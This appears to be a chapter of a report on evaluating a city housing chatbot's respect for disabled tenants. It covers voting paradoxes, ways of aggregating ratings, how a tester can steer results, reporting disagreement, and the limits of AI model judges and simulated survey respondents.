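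Vetoes cause trouble when two marginalised groups disagree. Suppose blind tenants want the chatbot to ask whether they use a screen reader, so that it can format its replies properly. Tenants with mental illnesses object to any question about health or disability because they fear their landlord will learn the answer. If both groups have a veto, they will block both versions, and the city will have no chatbot even if everyone would prefer either version to none. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, but that doesn't help when one group wants a question that the other objects to.

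The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the difficulty is general. If two people each have the final say over a different choice, their decisions can conflict with what everybody prefers. This happens when people care about choices that are others' to make, so limiting each group's veto to its own treatment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The officials can often avoid choosing. Tenants who want the question about screen readers could turn it on, and nobody else would see it. If one version has to serve everyone, the officials should look for one both groups can accept. If they can't find one, a named person has to choose, as with competing definitions of respect.

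### Three groups and three values

Majority voting has another problem when there are more than two options. Suppose the city can afford only one improvement to its chatbot, and three groups of equal size rank the options.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants in a dispute with their landlord | Privacy | Accuracy | Respect |
| Tenants facing eviction | Accuracy | Respect | Privacy |
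| Disabled tenants | Respect | Privacy | Accuracy |

Two of the three groups prefer privacy to accuracy, two prefer accuracy to respect, and two prefer respect to privacy. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses to another. An official who controls the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. If the first vote is between privacy and accuracy, privacy wins and then loses to respect. If the first vote is between accuracy and respect, accuracy wins and then loses to privacy.

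The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings fully solves the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that one might expect a procedure to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works whatever rankings people submit.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
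- **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

No procedure can meet all five when there are more than two options. The theorem therefore applies when a city ranks three chatbots or three priorities, but not to a decision to pass or fail a single reply, which has only two options.

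One solution is to relax a condition. The Borda count, which assigns points for each place in a ranking, does not satisfy independence, so people can manipulate the result by ranking a strong competitor to their favourite last. Majority voting also works if people's preferences follow a single scale. If tenants disagree only about how formal the chatbot should be, and each likes a tone less the further it is from their favourite, the median tenant's favourite tone wins a majority vote against any other.

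### What scores can add to rankings

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Scores contain more information, and several methods of combining them meet all five conditions once the conditions are restated for scores. Each method assumes something about how different people use the scale.

| Method | What it assumes | Its price |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | A 4 means the same from everyone | In the example the median is 5, so the objections disappear |
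| Sum or mean | The difference between 2 and 3 is equally large for everyone | A large group can outweigh a small one |
| Lowest score | One person's 2 is worse than another person's 3 | Everyone else's scores count for nothing |
| Number of people below a fixed line | Everyone draws the line between respectful and disrespectful in the same place | A mild slight counts as much as a humiliation |

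These assumptions are demanding. The three psychiatrists discussed earlier applied the same scale very differently. If people's thresholds can differ that much, even precise scores may not be comparable between people. Scores that aren't comparable contain no more usable information than rankings, so a close relative of Arrow's result applies again.

In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) still consider comparing people's well-being the most promising way around the theorem. But in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) argues that even with such comparisons, workable rules must ignore a range of questions about who gets what. For the housing test, counting the objectors in each group is probably the safest choice, because the tenants only have to agree on what "disrespectful" means. The officials can collect the objectors'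 reasons to find out how serious the objections are.

### Combining people's views and combining moral considerations

The rules so far combine different people's views about one thing. A verdict may also have to combine different considerations, such as whether a reply is accurate and whether it is respectful. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik call combining people's views social aggregation and combining considerations moral aggregation, and argue that social aggregation can't replace moral aggregation.

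Their example is a social media platform that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing it has one consideration in its favour, the protection of children, and one against, the loss of a historical document. Leaving it up has two in its favour, historical value and public access, and one against, the dignity of the child in the picture. Even if everyone agrees on these considerations, the result can depend on how the platform combines them. If it counts favourable considerations, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If it judges each option only by the consideration it treats as decisive for that option, the two options can both be judged bad. If any unfavourable consideration acts as a veto, neither option is acceptable.

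The two tasks can also interfere with each other. Suppose three people judge a reply that should pass only if it is both accurate and respectful.

| | Accurate? | Respectful? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Third evaluator | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The reply passes if the officials take a majority on each question and then apply the rule, but it fails if they take a majority of the final verdicts. Asking more people wouldn't show which order is right. The officials should therefore combine views on each question separately, using different people where necessary, and decide beforehand whether good advice can ever make up for an insult.

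### Steering the result

Because many rules are defensible, a dishonest tester can choose one that gives the result they want. Seth Baum warns that designers can pick "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". Baum's examples of manipulation come largely from politics and include voter suppression, loaded questions and gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one side). A city that wanted a good score could use milder versions of each.

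The city could change who takes part by inviting only disabled tenants who already like the chatbot. It could change the measurement by asking whether the reply was "kind and helpful". Or it could change how the scores are combined. If officials put the ten disabled tenants in a group called "tenants with additional needs" with 40 older people, four of whom object, the group's objection rate is 24%, compared with 80% for the disabled tenants alone. Each step might have an innocent explanation, and the city could still truthfully report that it had consulted disabled people.

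Influencing people's values isn't always wrong. Baum points out that teaching ethics does it, and a tenant may change her mind after hearing a good argument from another tenant. The officials therefore need a standard to separate good influence from bad. Baum argues that it can't come from the combined values, because the manipulation may already have changed them. The officials could use the law, or a principle such as not removing anyone because of the scores they give. As with the definition of respect, they should also publish the groups, questions, rule and pass mark before anyone scores a reply.

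### Reporting disagreement

The report should give each percentage with the number of people it is based on and a range of plausible values. These ranges use the Wilson method, which works better for small groups than the simple margin of error.

| Evaluators | Found the reply disrespectful | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled people | 9 of 90 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| Disabled tenants | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
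| Whole panel | 17 of 100 | 17% | 11% to 26% |

The ranges for the two groups are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is slightly less certain that most of the city's disabled tenants would object. If evaluators used a scale, the report should also show how many gave each score, since a mean of 3 could come from a panel whose members all chose 3 or from one split evenly between 1 and 5.

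When a test produces hundreds of replies, the officials can sort them by how much people agree about them. Lin and colleagues do this with a "consensus zone" and a "divergence zone". In their study, experts were unanimous about only around half of the replies. An automated judge must match people's verdict in the consensus zone, but in the divergence zone it only has to give a verdict that a reasonable person might give, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable.

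Reporting the zones separately can reveal problems that an overall figure hides. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained a model on posts that three people had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Its accuracy was 69% overall, but 80% on posts where all three people had agreed and 58% on the rest. Some of that gap is probably unavoidable, because a label that one of three people rejected is a less reliable standard. Training on the full split of votes, instead of the majority's label, didn't close the gap.

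The housing officials would have to define the zones by group. If they counted 80% agreement across the whole panel as consensus, the reply about the lift would qualify as respectful, because 83 of the 100 people accepted it. The reply belongs in the consensus zone only if most people in each relevant group give the same answer. The officials could then list the replies that both groups accept, those that both reject and those that divide them, with the reasons people gave. They should leave out names and any detail that could identify a disabled tenant, since there are only ten.

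## Using AI models in place of human evaluators

A panel of tenants can score a few hundred replies, but the chatbot may send thousands a month. Many organisations therefore use a model judge, an AI model that scores another system's outputs in place of a person. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives efficiency, scale and repeatability as the reasons. A model judge can also read threats and abuse that would distress a person.

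Model judges can apply a standard that people have already set, for instance by checking each reply against a rubric that disabled tenants wrote. The tenants have then made the decision, but the model may misapply it, as GPT-4o did when it overlooked most of the deformed guide canes. Model judges can also be used to guess what people would say without anyone asking them, for instance when an official tells the model to answer as a blind tenant would.

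### A scorer for each community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) presents a model judge that learns a community's standard from rated examples instead of written criteria. The researchers wanted to measure how well a picture matches the way a community wants to be portrayed. They worked with three disability organisations, two in Kenya for people with vision impairments and people of short stature respectively, and one in America for people with dwarfism. Blind Kenyans wanted braille displays to be drawn correctly, but they also wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that schooling blind children matters little because they have few job prospects.

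Each organisation built a library of 400 real photographs, sorted into themes such as education and employment, with a detailed description of each one. The researchers took 100 descriptions from each library and used three image generators of differing quality to make a picture from each description. One person from each organisation, the community lead, then rated the resulting 300 pictures from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The leads gave each picture a single overall rating because they couldn't consistently separate how it represented people from how well the generator had drawn it.

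The researchers used 70% of the ratings to train Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, and the rest to pick its best version. They tested the resulting Community Scorers on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, which the same leads rated.

The table shows how well each judge agreed with the lead. Kendall's tau compares the order in which two judges rank the pictures. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The figures in brackets are quadratic weighted kappas, which penalise a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Only judges that score on the leads' scale have one.

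| Judge | What it does | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Compares picture and prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | Predicts general taste in pictures | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | Has a model rate the match with the prompt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| VQ2 | Checks the picture by questions and answers | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
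| CAIRE | Rates cultural relevance | 0.17 (0.00) | 0.08 (−0.04) | 0.09 (0.07) |
| Phi-4 without training | Rates representation | −0.05 (−0.02) | −0.06 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.05) |
| Community Scorer | Rates representation after training | 0.22 (0.24) | 0.35 (0.46) | 0.50 (0.44) |

Training clearly helped, since the scorers beat the untrained Phi-4 by a statistically significant margin in every community. Their advantage over LLaVAScore, the strongest rival overall, was not significant in any community after correction for three comparisons. Most of the rivals also measure something other than representation, so they should be easy to beat. The researchers conclude that general understanding of pictures and language isn't enough, but they base this on an untrained model with only 4.6 billion parameters. A leading model of late 2026 with access to the photographs might do much better.

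The scorers improved with more ratings, up to around 300. One organisation supplied fewer than that, and its scorer was unreliable. Supplying that many ratings is hard for small groups with little time to spare, though even a few ratings were better than none.

The researchers also tried the scorers as filters that kept only pictures with a predicted score of 4 or 5. The untrained model kept 95% to 100% of the pictures, good or bad. The Community Scorers kept 69% to 90% of the pictures that the lead rated 4 or 5, and 20% to 50% of those that the lead rated 1 or 2. Filtering with the Community Scorers would noticeably improve what users see. But if the housing officials had a judge this accurate, 20% to 50% of the replies that tenants found demeaning would still get through, so the officials could not rely on its rating of any single reply.

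Before the leads saw any pictures, disability experts removed violent, sexual and grossly demeaning ones, such as a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf. This protected the leads, but the experts still had to look at those pictures, and the scorers were not tested on the worst material.

### Whether one lead can speak for a community

The researchers deliberately chose a single rater, citing Coyne's authority model. They argue that the leads earned the right to speak for their communities by building agreement before they rated anything. One of the Kenyan organisations represents more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments in 250 schools and colleges. It held a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments, then visited urban and rural schools and discussed the photographs with more than 50 members. After three months the lead could explain the community's priorities, such as showing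 learners with their hands correctly placed on a device and studying alongside sighted classmates. The lead would rate such a picture highly even if the device was slightly wrong, a judgement that a checklist might not have captured.

This is much better preparation than most evaluators get, and it spares other members from rating hundreds of pictures. But Coyne's model calls for a random or representative group, whereas each community had a single lead, a volunteer. Members helped choose the photographs, but only the leads rated the generated pictures, so the study can't show whether other members would have given the same scores. A lead's personal dislikes would pass into the scorer along with the community's priorities, and the scorer could then apply them to millions of pictures.

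The housing officials could use a lead from a tenants' organisation and still check whether other disabled tenants agree with the lead's scores. They could ask twenty of them, including some who belong to no organisation, to score fifty of the replies the lead scored. If those tenants agree with each other but not with the lead, the officials shouldn't train an AI judge on the lead's scores alone.

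### Predicting what a group would say

Imitation is tempting when a group is small or hard to reach. SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tests it with 20 datasets of people's answers to multiple-choice questions, covering opinions, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A model reads a description of a group and predicts what share of its members chose each answer. In its simplest form the score is

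S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error from guessing equal shares)

where the error is the percentage of predicted answers that somebody would need to reassign to get the real result. If 80% of a group says yes, an equal split is 30 points off. A model that predicts 68% is 12 points off and scores 60.

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than guessing that every answer was equally common. The final stage of training, which teaches models to follow instructions, improved predictions where people largely agreed but worsened them where people were most divided. Societal-values evaluations include many questions that divide people. Accuracy also fell when the models had to predict a specific group's answers, by 9.9 points for groups based on how religious people are and by 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues had picked the questions on which groups differed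 most, so these falls are probably near the worst case. None of the ten kinds of group they compared was based on disability.

Those models are now old. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 961 questions from older surveys and 250 from polls held after the models' training. They express accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth *r* respondents if its predictions are on average as accurate as a random sample of *r* people:

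r = V / G

Here V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's average squared error. The best model was as accurate as a sample of 23 people on the older surveys and 49 on the new polls, which came mainly from the United States and Western Europe. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, a sample of 23 is typically off by about 10 percentage points and a sample of 49 by about 7. On surveys such as Afrobarometer, which cover populations with less presence online, the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 people.

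The most impressive results concern subgroups in a weekly American poll. The strongest model predicted a subgroup's answers as accurately as a sample of 27 of its members, or 163 when its prompt included the real result for the whole population. A random panel of 1,000 might contain only ten blind tenants. Officials could in principle combine those tenants' answers with the model's prediction by counting the prediction as 27 extra people. If five of the ten object to a reply and the model predicts that 30% would, the combined estimate is (10 × 50% + 27 × 30%) / 37, or about 35%.

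This works only if the model is worth about 27 people on that kind of question. The poll covered demographic and political groups, and its questions included favourability ratings of public figures. Nobody has shown that the same number applies to blind people's views of a condescending reply. If the model were worth only 4 people, as guessing equal shares for every answer was on the older surveys, the combined estimate would be about as accurate as one from seven tenants, and the officials would have done better to use their ten tenants alone. Errors on some questions can also be much larger than the average suggests, since a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

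Using several models instead of one gives little extra protection against error. All sixteen together could stand in for 25 people, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was more than five points off, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. Three model judges that agree about a reply may therefore be making the same mistake, just as models reading one long definition can agree on a wrong answer.

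Showing a model real survey results helped much more than adding other models. On the weekly poll, adding twelve models to the strongest one was equivalent to adding 1.5 people, while showing the strongest model the real results of three other questions from the same survey was equivalent to adding 7. Bang and colleagues advise keeping human samples for underrepresented groups and high-stakes questions.

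Recent models often predict which way a group leans. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of group differences right about 79% to 83% of the time. A simple statistical model that used each group's past departures from the national result was right 77% of the time. Imam's company sells a simulation product, though these figures are for its competitors. Officials could use such predictions to decide which groups to ask first.

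### How imitations portray people

Percentages don't show whether a model describes a group as its members would. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers checked which of these two sets each model's answers were closer to.

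When asked what it is like to have a certain identity in America, the models often sounded like outsiders. Their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. On a five-point scale, a hundred answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three points. Raising the randomness setting turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's.

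Wang and colleagues attribute these faults to how the models are trained. Online text rarely identifies its author, so a phrase such as "blind person" often comes from somebody who is sighted, and training rewards the most likely wording over the range of what people say. They ran their tests in the summer of 2023 and predict that newer models will have the same faults as long as developers train them this way. A more recent study that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), argues that a simulated panel can match overall percentages without simulating the people in it.

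The evidence that models misportray groups is weakest for the task that most concerns the housing officials. When models judged whether a message was toxic or reworded one positively, their answers were no closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members. Wang and colleagues accept that replacing people may be permissible for some labelling that would be too expensive to do by hand. However, they tested these tasks only for race and gender, and a tester who also wants the reasons behind a score would have to ask for free text, where the evidence of misportrayal is stronger.

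Another of their objections would apply even to better models. Researchers have a history of simulating disability, for example by blindfolding sighted people, instead of involving disabled people. Hu and colleagues likewise warn that substitution takes away marginalised people's chance to shape decisions that affect them. Even a perfect forecast of the blind tenants' scores would only be evidence of their views. If the tenants have a claim to decide, the forecast doesn't satisfy it, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

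### Checking a model judge when people disagree

Testers usually check a model judge by collecting several people's ratings of each item, merging them into one "correct" label, and counting how often the judge matches it. Guerdan and colleagues show that this method can lead testers to select the wrong judge. When two answers seem reasonable but the form allows only one, a judge may choose differently from people.

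Suppose 100 tenants and two model judges assess a reply, and each judge scores it 100 times.

| | Only "respectful" is reasonable | Only "disrespectful" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Disrespectful" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 40 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Judge A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Judge B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Tenants who find both answers reasonable split evenly when they have to choose one, while judge A always picks "respectful". Judge B therefore looks perfect and judge A looks too lenient. But suppose the city holds back any reply that at least half the tenants could reasonably call disrespectful. The figure is 60% for both the tenants and judge A, but 45% for judge B, so judge A correctly holds the reply back and judge B wrongly sends it.

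Forced choices alone can't reveal this, because many different sets of opinions would produce the same 45. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing all the answers that people and models found reasonable. The reasoning doesn't depend on the exact size of that gap, which is uncertain because Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices. They had to assume how often people also found another answer reasonable, and they tried a range of values.

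Their first recommendation is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell evaluators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, evaluators should tick every answer they find reasonable, and the tester should compare how often people and the judge tick each one. Testers who have already collected forced-choice ratings can ask people to rate about 100 items both ways and use the difference to correct the rest. Ticking several answers takes more thought, so each rating may cost more.

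This method deals with replies that one person can read in two ways. It doesn't decide between groups with different values, so the officials should run the comparison separately for disabled tenants. Otherwise a judge could match the whole panel closely while missing most of what those tenants object to. They should also measure the judge's agreement with people against a realistic ceiling. In the Community Scorers study, the lead for vision impairment rated some pictures again six months later, and the two sets of ratings had a kappa of 0.54. The scorer's 0.24 is low compared with that, but the gap is smaller than it would be against a perfect 1.

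### When to ask people again

That lead's second ratings also show why a judge can go out of date. In several cases the lead rated more strictly the second time, after noticing a blindfold or an implausible guide dog they had missed before. The researchers interpret this as growing skill. A judge that had learned from the first ratings would keep applying the more lenient standard.

None of these studies tested how often people should check a judge, so the officials have to decide for themselves. They should collect new scores from people when the supplier changes the chatbot or the judge, when tenants start asking about something new, when the rubric changes, or when the service reaches a group that was not part of the original scoring. Old human answers can remain useful for a while. In the weekly poll, the result of the same question a median of 12 days earlier was as informative as polling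 286 people, and far more informative than any unaided model. But opinions about a chatbot could change quickly after a well-publicised mistake.

Between such events, the officials could have tenants score fifty recent replies each month without seeing the judge's scores. The sample must include replies that the judge passed, because otherwise nobody would review the insults it missed. With fifty replies, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a slightly lower rate in one month could easily be chance. If agreement falls well below 80%, or if disabled tenants start rejecting replies that the judge passes, the city should stop publishing the judge's scores until tenants have rated enough new replies to correct the judge.
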